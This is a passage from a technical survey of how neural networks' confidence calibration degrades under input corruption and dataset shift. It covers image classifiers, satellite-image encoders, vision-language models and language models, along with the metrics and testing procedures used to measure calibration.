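$$\max_k \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} p_k^{(m)} \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} \max_k p_k^{(m)}$$

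The left side is the ensemble's confidence and the right side is the average confidence of its members. The two are equal only if some class is the top choice of every member. Suppose five networks each have a confidence of 0.9. If all five choose "dog", the ensemble's confidence is 0.9. If a corruption leads two of them to choose "cat" and give "dog" no probability, the ensemble's confidence in "dog" is 3 × 0.9/5 = 0.54, although no network has become less confident.

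The ensemble had ten times as many weights as a single network, so Ovadia and colleagues also trained single networks with twice as many filters. These were no better calibrated under medium or strong corruption, which suggests that size alone did not explain the ensemble's better calibration. Most of the benefit came from the first five networks, though ensembles of up to 50 still improved a little. An ensemble of five needs five times the computation and storage of a single network.

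The ensemble's advantage was smaller outside photographs. On the advertising data, where the model predicts whether a user will click, the median ECE was 0.100 for the ensemble, 0.097 for the single network, and 0.085 for dropout. The ensemble had the best Brier score at most perturbation strengths, but dropout scored better once the perturbation replaced more than 60% of the categorical values. On handwritten digits, variational inference was the least accurate method on clean images but had by far the best Brier score under strong shifts. Ovadia and colleagues found it difficult to get variational inference working on ImageNet.

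Their text experiment has no ECE curve. The shifted documents came from ten newsgroups that were missing from the training data, so none of the model's classes was correct. Only the ensemble was consistently less certain about these documents than about familiar ones.

### Are newer and larger networks worse calibrated?

Guo and colleagues found that depth and width affect calibration, and many readers concluded that larger, more accurate networks would be more overconfident. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) tested this on 180 image classifiers from 16 families. The Vision Transformer (ViT), which applies an architecture from language models to patches of an image, and MLP-Mixer were both accurate and well calibrated on clean ImageNet pictures. Under corruption, the ECE of these two recent designs, neither of which uses convolutions,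 rose more slowly than that of the other families.

Within most model families, the larger networks had a slightly higher ECE on clean images and a lower one under strong corruption, most clearly after temperature scaling. In one pair of ViT models, the larger had an ECE of 0.017 and an error rate of 11.8%, compared with 0.010 and 19.4% for the smaller. Minderer and colleagues calculated the cost of using each model in a system that can pass cases to a person, and the larger model in this pair had the lower cost in every setting they tried. A slightly higher ECE on clean images is therefore a poor reason to reject a much more accurate network.

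The trend on clean data also depends on the number of bins used to compute ECE. In one family of ResNets, changing that number reversed the sign of the correlation between ECE and classification error. Measured ECE has less upward bias for accurate models, so using many bins can make less accurate models look worse calibrated than they are.

The amount of pretraining data made no consistent difference on clean images. For one ResNet, the ECE after temperature scaling was 0.0185 with 1.3 million pretraining images, 0.0182 with 12.8 million and 0.0185 with 300 million. Minderer and colleagues used 100 equal-count bins and 40,000 test images. The formula for estimation bias then gives a measured ECE of about 0.016 for a calibrated model with confidences near 0.8, and somewhat less with confidences closer to 1. Much of the 0.0185 could therefore be noise, which might hide a small effect of pretraining.

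Neither size nor the amount of pretraining explained the differences between families, so Minderer and colleagues suggest that architecture is a major cause. This remains a hypothesis because they did not train matched networks that differed only in architecture.

### Networks that are underconfident on clean images

Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) compared three current designs (ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT) with three older ones (ResNet, ViT and Swin Transformer) on ImageNet and 95 corrupted versions of it in *Beyond Overconfidence*. On clean images, the current models were underconfident. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094 on these images, while ViT had 81.8% and 0.038. As corruption increased, the older models' ECE rose as usual, but the current models' ECE fell along with their accuracy.

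A falling ECE is weak evidence for the improved robustness that Hekler and colleagues describe. In both groups, confidence rose relative to accuracy as corruption increased, which at first lowers the ECE of an underconfident model. Minderer and colleagues had already seen the same pattern in EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, the only family in their study trained with *label smoothing*. Label smoothing makes a network less confident by setting the training target for the correct class slightly below 1 and spreading the difference over the other classes. After temperature scaling removed the underconfidence on clean images, the family's ECE rose with corruption, as it did for every other family.

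They then trained one network design with different amounts of label smoothing. Before temperature scaling, each amount worked best over a particular range of corruption levels. After scaling, the network trained without label smoothing had the lowest ECE at every level. In this experiment, label smoothing had only changed the corruption level at which confidence happened to match accuracy.

A smaller rise in the signed gap would be better evidence of robustness. Hekler and colleagues report that the reliability diagrams of the current models moved less towards overconfidence than those of the older ones. On ImageNet-V2, a set of newly collected photographs, however, the current models' ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037 and the older models' rose by 0.016 to 0.051. If every current model was underconfident throughout and every older one was overconfident, their signed gaps rose by these same amounts.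 The two ranges overlap, so the current models' confidence did not clearly follow accuracy any better on this set.

The falling curves also disappeared when the researchers retrained ConvNeXt and BEiT on photographs of skin lesions and applied 15 kinds of corruption. ECE rose with classification error, as it did for the older designs. They conclude that the behaviour on ImageNet came from training, particularly pretraining on large amounts of similar data, and not from the architecture. However, the current models differ from the older ones in architecture, pretraining and regularization at once, so the study could not separate the effects of each.

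*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) reports a clearer benefit from pretraining. It compares classifiers trained from scratch with ones fine-tuned from foundation models, large networks pretrained on broad datasets. The fine-tuned classifiers had substantially lower ECEs and Brier scores under shift, even when the others were recalibrated with a strong method. A separate analysis attributes the difference to pretraining, not model size. This is compatible with the result of Minderer and colleagues, who varied the amount of pretraining data and measured the effect on clean images.

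The same study found that combining entropy regularization with label smoothing, both of which discourage high confidence, gave the best unadjusted calibration under shift on six of eight data sets. The combination often worsened calibration on ordinary test data, as one would expect if the training had mainly lowered confidence everywhere.

### Satellite images under cloud, noise and blur

The most detailed recent measurements come from satellite and aerial imagery. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) searched 152 papers on foundation models for such images and found that none reported a calibration error. They then tested 16 *frozen encoders*, models with fixed weights that turn each image into a list of numbers called an embedding. On top of each encoder, they trained a linear classifier of the same design. Eight encoders were trained on satellite or aerial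 images, seven were trained on ordinary photographs, and one was a baseline with random filters.

The main experiment used four classification data sets and applied cloud with shadows, sensor noise, and satellite motion blur at five levels each. The two pretrained groups had almost equal accuracy on clean images, at 84.7% and 83.9%. Their average ECEs were as follows.

| Corruption | Pretraining images | Clean | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
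|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud | Satellite or aerial | 0.034 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Cloud | Ordinary | 0.038 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Sensor noise | Satellite or aerial | 0.034 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Sensor noise | Ordinary | 0.038 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Motion blur | Satellite or aerial | 0.034 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
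| Motion blur | Ordinary | 0.038 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

The encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images had the higher average ECE in all 15 corrupted conditions, and nearly all the calibration errors were toward overconfidence. Specialized pretraining gave no accuracy advantage under corruption either.

On the two data sets that include light outside the visible range, each encoder used whichever set of bands gave it the higher accuracy. To check whether this choice caused the difference, Lehmann and colleagues looked separately at the two data sets with only red, green and blue. On clean images, the ECE was 0.023 for the satellite group and 0.024 for the ordinary group. It rose to 0.44 and 0.25 at cloud level 3, and to 0.60 and 0.39 at level 5, so the choice of bands does not explain the difference. However, the satellite group was less accurate on these clean images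 (88.4%, compared with 91.7%), so lower accuracy under cloud may account for part of the difference.

Cloud covers about 20% of the picture at level 1 and all of it at level 5. At level 5, the 16 encoders had an average accuracy of 15% and an average ECE of about 0.50, which implies a mean confidence of roughly 0.65. They were overconfident, but this may be on pictures that nobody could classify. The results at levels 1 and 2 are more relevant to ordinary use, and the two groups already differed there.

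### Clean rankings that stop predicting corrupted ones

Lehmann and colleagues also asked whether a buyer could choose an encoder from its clean results. They compared rankings with Kendall's τ, the number of pairs two rankings put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings have a τ of 1, and unrelated ones are near 0.

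The τ between the encoders' clean ranking and their ranking at cloud level 3 was 0.39 for accuracy but only 0.07 for ECE. Sixteen encoders form 120 pairs, so if there are no ties, a τ of 0.07 means that about 64 pairs kept their order and 56 reversed it, close to the even split expected by chance. Clean accuracy predicted the ECE ranking at cloud level 3 somewhat better than clean ECE did (τ = 0.27). The ECE rankings at levels 3 and 5 agreed well with each other (τ = 0.72), so the order under cloud was not random.

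Some of the mismatch probably comes from noise in the clean ranking. Thirteen of the 16 clean ECEs were between 0.020 and 0.044, and three of the four test sets had only about 1,000 images. Estimation bias and sampling error can easily reorder values that close together. The researchers computed uncertainty bands by resampling the encoders, which does not cover this error. A clean ECE from a test set of this size would still not help someone choose an encoder, but it is less certain that true calibration on clean images is unrelated to calibration under cloud.

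Swin-Tiny, a small network pretrained on ordinary photographs, had the highest ECE on clean images (0.064) and the lowest at cloud level 3 (0.09). Temperature scaling fitted on clean images raised its level 3 ECE by 0.069. Because the scaling increased overconfidence, its temperature must have been below 1, so the network was probably underconfident on clean images. That would have offset some of the overconfidence caused by clouds, as with the models in the ImageNet studies. It does not fully explain the low ECE at level 3, since Swin-Tiny's scaled ECE of about 0.16 was still the lowest at that level. At level 5, however, its scaled ECE was about 0.40, and five other encoders had lower values.

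The rankings also depended on the corruption. Under sensor noise, the τ for accuracy was 0.05 at level 3, so clean accuracy predicted little there either. Lehmann and colleagues repeated the noise and blur tests on five data sets in which the model labels every pixel. Neither the accuracy ranking nor the calibration ranking from clean data held under noise.

### Three attempted remedies, and abstention

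Temperature scaling barely changed the average ECE for the satellite group at cloud level 3, from 0.400 to 0.403.

At cloud level 3, the ensembles reduced the average ECE by 0.039 for the satellite group and 0.007 for the ordinary group, a much smaller benefit than Ovadia and colleagues found with theirs. Unlike those ensembles, each of Lehmann and colleagues' ensembles consisted of five linear classifiers trained on the same frozen embeddings. A corruption therefore distorts an embedding identically for all five, which leaves them less room to disagree. The last-layer methods of 2019 had a similar restriction, and on CIFAR-10 they were no better calibrated than a single network.

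The third remedy replaced the linear classifier with a Gaussian process, which gives a range of plausible functions instead of one. This roughly halved the ECE under heavy cloud at similar accuracy, but raised the ECE on clean images from about 0.036 to 0.108. One would expect the same pattern from a model that was only less confident everywhere. Fitting a temperature to the Gaussian process on clean images and repeating the cloud test would show whether it has any advantage beyond lower confidence.

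Lehmann and colleagues also tested whether the models could avoid errors by abstaining on their least confident 10% of answers. The gain in accuracy shrank to about zero as the corruption became stronger, and they conclude that confidence is not a reliable signal for abstention under these conditions. Part of the decline is unavoidable. If accuracy is a, and a is at most 0.9, even a perfect ranking that discards only wrong answers raises accuracy by

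$$\frac{a}{0.9} - a = \frac{a}{9}$$

The largest possible gain is therefore 9.3 points on clean images, where average accuracy was 84%, 3.8 points at cloud level 3, and 1.7 points at level 5. This falling maximum does not explain why the gain became slightly negative for a few encoders, whose least confident answers were more accurate than average.

The excess area under the risk–coverage curve rose from 0.038 on clean images to 0.187 at cloud level 3 and 0.201 at level 5. With constant confidence, it would be −a ln a, where a is accuracy, which gives about 0.15, 0.37 and 0.28 at the average accuracies for these conditions. The encoders' values are roughly 26%, 51% and 71% of those constant-confidence values, so confidence lost much of its ability to rank answers but kept some at level 3. These percentages are approximate because they combine averages over many encoders and data sets. An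 error-detection AUROC at each level would measure more directly how well confidence ranks answers.

### Does a rigid embedding explain the overconfidence?

Lehmann and colleagues propose that pretraining on satellite images makes the embeddings too rigid. If a corrupted picture produces nearly the same embedding as the clean one, the embedding carries little information about the corruption, and the classifier's confidence stays high. They measured rigidity with *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), which compares the relative positions of the clean pictures' embeddings with those of the corrupted pictures' embeddings. A value of 1 means the two arrangements are the same, apart from rotation and overall scale.

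Several measurements fit the proposal. Average CKA was about 0.82 for the satellite group and 0.61 for the ordinary group. In the satellite group, confidence was almost unrelated to how far an embedding had moved. About 14% of that group's predictions were wrong, had confidence above 0.9, and had embeddings that had moved more than the median distance, compared with 6% in the ordinary group. More rigid encoders also tended to have larger increases in ECE in all 15 corrupted conditions, with a median correlation of 0.39. Six of these correlations were statistically significant, but all 15 come from the same 15 encoders, so they are not separate confirmations.

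The accuracy results are harder to reconcile with the proposal. Average accuracy across the encoders fell from 84% to 34% at cloud level 3, so at least half the predictions changed. A linear classifier's output depends only on the embedding, so the embeddings must have moved enough to change the chosen class.

CKA can stay high even if a corruption moves all the embeddings in the same direction, because the calculation first subtracts the average embedding from each set. A linear classifier computes its scores as Wz + b, where z is the embedding. If a corruption adds the same vector d to every embedding, it adds Wd to every picture's scores. If Wd strongly favours "forest", the classifier will label every picture "forest" with a confidence near 1, while CKA remains exactly 1. The overconfidence would then come from a large shared movement rather than a lack of movement. The researchers also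 recorded how far individual embeddings moved, and analysing the shared part of that movement could distinguish the two explanations.

Panopticon, an encoder designed to accept images from any sensor, is a clear exception. It was rigid, with a CKA of 0.79, but only 3% of its predictions were confident errors of this kind, the lowest share of any encoder. Lehmann and colleagues accept that rigidity is not enough to cause overconfidence and describe their evidence as correlational. The two groups also differ in architecture, size and training recipe. Pretraining on ordinary photographs, for example, often includes blurred and recoloured copies, which could prepare an encoder for corruption. A decisive test would be to train the same architecture in the same way on each kind of image. It is also unknown whether the difference would remain after fine-tuning the encoders.

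### What carries over to another model or perturbation

In the image studies, confidence usually fell less than accuracy, so the signed gap rose with perturbation strength. How much it rose depended heavily on the type of perturbation. At level 3, the ordinary encoders in the satellite study had an average ECE of 0.07 under motion blur and 0.43 under sensor noise. That difference is larger than the difference between the two groups of encoders under either corruption. The levels are not equivalent across corruptions, but a curve for blur would still have been a poor guide to calibration under noise.

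Studies disagree on whether good calibration on clean data predicts good calibration under shift. Minderer and colleagues found that it did across architectures, whereas Lehmann and colleagues found almost no relation. Differences in study design may explain much of this. Minderer and colleagues compared very different networks, from AlexNet (2012) to ViT, on 40,000 clean images, so many of the differences in clean calibration were large and well measured. Lehmann and colleagues compared encoders with nearly equal clean ECEs on much smaller test sets. A large difference in clean calibration may therefore help predict calibration under shift even if a small one does not.

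The effect of pretraining is also unsettled. Hekler and colleagues suspect that pretraining on similar data protected the current models on ImageNet, but the satellite encoders were also pretrained on images similar to their test data and were the more overconfident group. Similar pretraining data is therefore not enough protection on its own. None of these studies varied the pretraining data while keeping the architecture and the rest of the training fixed.

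## Running the test on language and vision-language models

A classifier gives a probability for each class, so its confidence and errors need little interpretation. Language and vision-language models write text, so before perturbing anything, the tester has to choose what counts as confidence, how to mark free-text answers and how to treat refusals. The tester then has to apply the same choices at every perturbation strength.

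### Three kinds of confidence

*Token confidence* uses the probabilities the model gave to the tokens (pieces of text) in its answer. One token is enough when the answer is a letter in a multiple-choice test. For longer answers, the tester has to combine several probabilities. Multiplying them penalizes length, since ten tokens with a probability of 0.95 each give a product of 0.60, so researchers often use an average instead. Even then, the result applies to only one wording of the answer. If the model splits most of its probability between "Kyoto" and "Kyoto, Japan", both may have low token confidence even though they name the same place.

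*Stated confidence* is a number the model writes when prompted to rate how likely its answer is to be correct. It is available even for commercial models whose providers don't release token probabilities.

*Sample agreement* is the share of repeated answers to the same question that match the most common one. It requires several runs per question, and the tester may not control how random the runs are. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) had to use the provider's default setting for one commercial model. Agreement is also noisy. Suppose a model gives its main answer with probability 0.8 on every question, and that answer is right 80% of the time. In ten samples, the main answer may appear ten times for one question and six times for another, although it is equally likely to be right in both cases. The ECE would be about 0.10 even with unlimited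 questions, and only more samples per question would reduce it.

Token confidence also depends on the text that comes before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested five open models on four sets of questions. They kept each answer, its stated confidence and its grade fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when they measured its token probabilities. When the answer followed the question alone, mean token confidence was 0.149 and fell below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. When it followed the prompt that had originally produced it, mean token confidence was 0.732 and exceeded accuracy in all 20.

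This change moved the difference between the ECEs of stated and token confidence by 0.287 on average, and in 8 of the 20 combinations it reversed which kind of confidence was better calibrated. Switching to another ECE estimator moved the difference by at most 0.027. In a perturbation test, the tester should therefore read token probabilities after the prompt that produced the answer, and keep the prompt's wording the same at every perturbation strength.

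### Marking answers and counting refusals

A perturbation can make answers vaguer as well as wrong. Borszukovszki and colleagues asked Claude 3 Opus to identify the location shown in a photograph of the Togetsukyo Bridge in Kyoto. On the original picture, the model named the bridge with 90% confidence. At blur levels 1 to 3 it placed the scene in Kyoto, with confidences of 80%, 75% and 70%. At level 4 it answered Lake Como in Italy (75%), and at level 5 it wrote only "Lake" (60%). A grader who requires the bridge's name would record the first error at level 1, while one who accepts the city would record it at level 4.

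Borszukovszki and colleagues marked more than 3,700 answers by hand because automatic marks didn't match human marks closely enough. It takes less work to accept any answer that contains the reference answer, or to have a second language model sort the answers into correct, incorrect and not attempted, as *IRB* (2026) does. But an automatic marker's error rate may change with perturbation strength. Suppose true accuracy falls from 90% to 60%, and the marker rejects 5% of the right answers on clean inputs but 15% at the highest strength. Measured accuracy then falls from 85.5% to 51%, so overconfidence appears to rise by 4.5 points more than it really does. Checking a random sample by hand at each strength would show whether the marker's error rate changes.

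The tester also needs a rule for refusals. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 questions at the highest strength and answers the other 60 with a mean confidence of 0.85, getting 39 right. If the tester leaves out the refusals, as Borszukovszki and colleagues did, the gap between mean confidence and accuracy is 0.20. If the model had instead guessed on those 40 questions with the same confidence and got ten right, the gap would be 0.36. Treating each refusal as a wrong answer with zero confidence lowers the gap to 0.12, and under that rule a model that refused everything would have an ECE of zero. Leaving refusals out is clearer, as long as the report plots the refusal rate next to the ECE.

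Some responses are hard to classify. Under the strongest noise, GPT-4 Vision wrote that it could not make out what was on a sheep, then gave a confidence of 30%. Gemini Pro Vision declined to answer eight times because distorted pictures triggered its safety settings. These refusals have little to do with uncertainty about the answer. The tester should report how often a model answers without giving a readable confidence, since dropping those answers changes the test set.

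### Stated confidences that take only a few values

Stated confidences tend to be round numbers between 80% and 100%. Borszukovszki and colleagues had so few answers below that range that they drew their reliability diagrams with four bins over the whole scale. With ten equal-width bins, most would be empty, and the ECE can depend on which side of a boundary a popular value falls. An invented set of 100 answers shows the effect:

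| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 30 | 27 |
| 0.90 | 40 | 32 |
| 0.95 | 30 | 27 |

If each bin includes its upper end, the answers at 0.90 join those at 0.85, their gaps partly cancel, and the ECE is 0.04. If each bin includes its lower end, the answers at 0.90 join those at 0.95 and the ECE is 0.07. Equal-count bins are no better, because they must split tied answers arbitrarily. A simple remedy is to give each stated value its own bin and merge only rare values, which gives an ECE of 0.07 here.

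When token probabilities are available, the tester can instead average the confidence values the model might have written, weighted by their probabilities. Two answers with a written confidence of 90% can then receive different confidences. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) tried this averaging in a training method but found that the resulting confidences still varied too little to be useful there.

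### Three commercial models under noise, blur and compression

Borszukovszki and colleagues tested GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus, all now several generations old. They applied Gaussian noise, defocus blur and JPEG compression, each at five levels, and asked each model for an answer followed by a confidence between 0 and 100%. They left out motion blur and zoom blur because these might change a picture's meaning.

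On the easier questions, accuracy fell slightly while stated confidence stayed fairly stable. The ECE rose most under Gaussian noise, particularly for Claude and Gemini, and very little under blur or compression. Those small rises are weak evidence because, with only 36 pictures, a calibrated model that stated 0.9 every time would have an average ECE of about 0.04 by chance alone. On the harder questions, the ECE rose more clearly under all three corruptions. These questions were nearly impossible, and one of the researchers had helped design them for an earlier study.

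GPT-4 Vision had the lowest ECE on both sets. Refusals may explain part of this, because GPT-4 Vision refused far more often than the other models under blur and on the harder questions. But refusals do not explain all of it, since the three models refused at similar rates under noise on the easier questions and still differed in calibration.

A third task asked the models to count objects and give a 95% confidence interval. A calibrated model's intervals would contain the true number 95% of the time, but these mostly did so less than 25% of the time, even on clean pictures, which left little room for corruption to make them worse. Of 208 requests each, GPT-4 Vision declined nine, Gemini two and Claude none.

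### Stated and token confidence in low light

Open models let a tester compare a model's stated confidence with its token confidence on the same answers. Ferdous, an independent researcher, did this with two small models, Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM. He used 100 photographs of food, each with four possible labels, and applied six kinds of damage at three levels. Token confidence was the mean probability of the tokens in the answer.

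Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy was at least 0.87 in every condition except the darkest, where the pictures kept 15% of their brightness and had added noise. In that condition, accuracy fell from 0.99 to 0.22, close to the 0.25 expected from guessing. Stated confidence fell by 0.029 and token confidence by 0.057, about 4% and 7% of the drop in accuracy. The ECE reached 0.650 for stated confidence and 0.606 for token confidence. SmolVLM's accuracy fell from 0.97 to 0.42, while its token confidence fell from 0.935 to 0.838, 18% of the drop in accuracy. Ferdous did not test whether people could still recognize the food, so the darkest pictures may contain little usable information, but a confidence near 0.87 would still be far too high.

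On clean pictures, the reliability diagrams for Qwen2-VL-2B's stated confidence and token confidence look alike because nearly all the answers are right and nearly all the confidences are high. The diagrams do not show the difference in error-detection AUROC mentioned earlier, 0.49 for stated confidence and 0.92 for token confidence. Both values depend on a single wrong answer. Resampling the 100 answers can only repeat that error, so the narrow intervals around the values do not reflect how much a different error could change them.

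Ferdous names four conditions in which token confidence has a statistically robust advantage over stated confidence, but each contains only one error. The conditions with more errors give better evidence. Under the strongest motion blur, with seven errors, the AUROC was 0.57 for stated confidence and 0.96 for token confidence. Under the strongest loss of resolution, with eight errors, the values were 0.50 and 0.95. The advantage disappeared in the darkest pictures, where stated confidence scored 0.68 and token confidence 0.62.

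The prompt may partly explain why the stated confidence was nearly constant. It included a sample answer with a confidence of 85, and Ferdous chose it after trying three versions on five pictures. SmolVLM gave a readable confidence in only one of 15 attempts, so he could not test its stated confidence. Larger models can also state uninformative confidences. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a case study on judging writers' ages, the stated confidence of five out of six frontier models was either unrelated to correctness or tended to be higher for wrong answers.

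### Why a clean-data temperature made low light worse

Ferdous also fitted a temperature (T = 0.50) to Qwen2-VL-2B's stated confidences on separate clean pictures and applied it unchanged to every condition.

| Brightness kept | Accuracy | ECE before scaling | ECE after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.99 | 0.090 | 0.002 |
| 50% | 0.99 | 0.103 | 0.007 |
| 30% | 0.92 | 0.039 | 0.067 |
| 15% | 0.22 | 0.650 | 0.756 |

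The unscaled ECE falls before it rises because the model starts out underconfident. It states about 0.90 on clean pictures and is right 99% of the time. A temperature below 1 corrects this by raising the confidence. A stated confidence has no class scores to divide, but the results match the two-outcome version of temperature scaling:

$$p' = \frac{p^{1/T}}{p^{1/T} + (1-p)^{1/T}}$$

Setting T = 0.50 raises a confidence of 0.90 to 0.988, almost exactly the clean accuracy. In the darkest pictures, it raises confidence from 0.87 to 0.978, even further above the accuracy of 0.22.

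Ferdous attributes the failure to the lack of information in a nearly constant confidence. That explains why scaling could not separate right answers from wrong ones, but the ECE rose because the temperature moved confidence in the wrong direction. Raising confidence from 0.90 to 0.988 brings it closer to accuracy only if accuracy is above the midpoint, about 0.944. Consistent with this, scaling lowered the ECE in all 13 conditions with an accuracy of at least 0.95 and raised it in five of the other six. A temperature above 1 would have reduced the error in the darkest pictures, but the scaling formula never takes a confidence of 0.87 below 0.5, so a gap of at least 0.28 would have remained.

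### When corruption corrects some answers and spoils others

In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2026) built BENCH-C, a set of 849 multiple-choice questions about pictures. They tested 13 models under 19 corruptions at five levels and converted each model's scores for the options into probabilities. They selected questions whose answers tended to change under corruption, so the failure rates are higher than a user would normally see.

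Mild corruption sometimes raised accuracy, but average accuracy fell for every model, by between 4.0 and 11.5 points. Corruption turned a right answer into a wrong one in 12.04% of the comparisons and a wrong answer into a right one in 4.82%. A small change in accuracy can therefore hide many changed answers. Sui and colleagues found that the probabilities could get worse even when accuracy improved, as judged by a score based mainly on this quantity for each answer:

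$$C = |c - \hat{p}|$$

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and p̂ is the confidence.

The results for C give a lower bound on the mean confidence in the new errors. If a model answered correctly with confidence p on the clean picture and incorrectly with confidence p′ on the corrupted one, C changed from 1 − p to p′. The average change was 0.679, so p + p′ averaged 1.679. Since p cannot exceed 1, the mean confidence in the new wrong answers was at least 0.679.

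C can increase without calibration getting worse. If a perfectly calibrated model's accuracy and confidence both fall from 0.9 to 0.7 on every question, its average C rises from 0.18 to 0.42 while its calibration error stays at zero. Overconfidence can also produce a better (lower) C. If answers are right 80% of the time, a calibrated confidence of 0.8 gives an average C of 0.32, but a confidence of 1 gives 0.20. Sui and colleagues state that C is not an estimate of calibration error. Determining how calibration changed would require an ECE curve from the same probabilities.

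For commercial models whose scores are not available, they estimated the option probabilities by asking the same question repeatedly. On one model where they could use both methods, the two gave almost identical average robustness scores (−0.037 and −0.036), but this comparison covered only one corruption and 100 questions.

### What trained confidence learns to follow

Training a model to predict its own accuracy might avoid the problem of unreliable statements. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) tests this approach on ten open models, using multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic. Before answering, each model predicted the probability it would give to the correct option. A small added component read this prediction from the network's internal state. The test questions came from categories left out of training.

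The correlation between the models' stated confidence and that probability was 0.04 before training and 0.73 after. Part of the improvement may come from the new way of reading confidence, since the untrained models had to write a number.

Yax and colleagues then compared the trained confidence with *output consistency*, which is high when a model puts nearly all its probability on one option, right or wrong. Trained confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy on questions close to the training data, and with consistency on more distant ones. For one model trained on medical questions, confidence on new medical topics had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. For models trained on arithmetic, confidence followed accuracy on new arithmetic questions but consistency on science and medicine questions.

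This matters for perturbation tests because a model can be consistently wrong. If blur leads it to choose "Lake Como" every time, confidence that follows consistency will stay high. This is an inference, since Yax and colleagues varied the topic of the questions but did not perturb them. They also report correlations instead of ECE, and confidence that is always 20 points too high can still correlate perfectly with accuracy. All the models were small, and none reasoned in writing before answering.

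### Typing errors, rewording and misleading passages

Calibration figures for text at several perturbation strengths are rare. *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos on LLM Performance* (2026) applies typing errors at rates of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, but measures performance, not calibration. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) reports ECE. With 20% character typos, the smallest model in one comparison lost 10 points of accuracy on a set of sentence pairs and changed 17% of its decisions, while a larger model changed only 5%. The smallest model's ECE rose by 0.030, with a 95% interval from −0.02 to 0.09, so the study could not establish that calibration had worsened.

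On sentence pairs designed to mislead models that rely on matching words, the same typos raised the ECE by 0.069 for one type of output and lowered it by 0.014 for another. The researchers attribute the decrease to typos breaking up the word matches, although the interval for the decrease also included zero.

Typos can also make a model's confidence less useful for telling correct answers from wrong ones. *Unsure but Certain* (2026) tested a language model on school mathematics problems. The error-detection AUROC was 0.666 on clean text, 0.633 with real human typos and 0.575 with artificially swapped characters. Accuracy was 0.765 with the human typos, which left the numbers intact, but 0.37 with swapped characters. Swapping the digits in a number can change the correct answer, so accuracy may be lower partly because some labels no longer match their problems.

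Rewording has no natural scale of strength. The tester should also separate changes to the question from changes to the request for confidence. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a robustness score for stated confidence of 0.986 when the researchers reworded the prompt for the answer and 0.913 when they reworded the request for confidence. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) found that models stated higher confidence when told to act as an expert and lower confidence when told to act as a novice, with little change in accuracy. Such prompts can therefore change the ECE even when the questions are no harder.

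Misleading documents are easy to count, but their effect may not grow steadily with their number. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026), systems that search for and summarize documents adopted a planted false conclusion in 0% of cases with no misleading document, 54.7% with one and 58.3% with five. A useful curve would need intermediate steps between zero and one, such as a misleading document that is less prominent or less detailed.

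Yigit-Sert (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, gave two models three passages per question and varied how many were false. Among questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly without passages, it got 38%, 42%, 46% and 57% wrong with zero, one, two and three false passages, respectively. Adding text was a perturbation even when none of it was false, so the baseline should also include a run without passages. Yigit-Sert rated the assertiveness of wrong answers by hand from 0 to 2 and found that it rose with misleading passages. These ratings cannot be used to calculate an ECE because they are not probabilities and leave out the right answers.

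Telling a model to abstain when unsure may not help. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), three small models gave 2,350 answers instead of abstaining when shown a misleading passage. Of these answers, 59.6% repeated the passage's false claim and only 4.3% were correct.

A misleading message can move two measures of a model's confidence in opposite directions. *Not One Belief* (2026) compared a model's stated confidence with the output of a probe, a small predictor fitted to the model's internal state, on 195 trivia questions before and after a persuasive message.

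| Measure of confidence | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.497 | 0.375 | 0.564 | 0.729 |
| Probe | 0.118 | 0.260 | 0.848 | 0.649 |

The ECE of stated confidence fell, but the model remained underconfident by about 30 points, and the probe's ECE more than doubled. A tester who recorded only stated confidence would report that calibration had improved.

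## Testing whether a recalibrated model stays calibrated under perturbation

Developers usually judge a recalibration method on clean data. To check whether the improvement lasts on perturbed inputs, a tester can compare the ECE curve for the model's original confidences with the curve for the recalibrated ones.

### Comparing the curves before and after

1. Divide the labelled data that the model did not train on into a calibration split and a test split. Keep all versions of one photograph in the same split.
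2. Fit the recalibration method on the calibration split. Make every other choice there too, such as the number of bins or the noise levels, and change nothing afterwards.
3. Run the sweep on the test split and save the raw scores at every strength, along with anything else the method needs.
4. Compute the confidences with and without recalibration from the same saved scores.
5. At each strength, plot the ECE and the signed gap before and after. Resample whole inputs to get an interval for the change in ECE.

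For ImageNet, Tomani and colleagues (2023) fitted their methods on 12,500 images and tested them on another 37,500. The graph should also have a curve for ordinary temperature scaling, because a more elaborate method needs to beat that simpler one as well as the uncalibrated model.

The comparison has to include clean inputs (perturbation strength zero). Lowering every confidence reduces an overconfident model's ECE at high strengths, but it can make the model underconfident on clean inputs, and averaging over strengths can hide this. Nearly constant confidences can also produce a low ECE, so *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of language models as judges, uses the Brier score and the negative log-likelihood as its main measures and the ECE as a secondary one.

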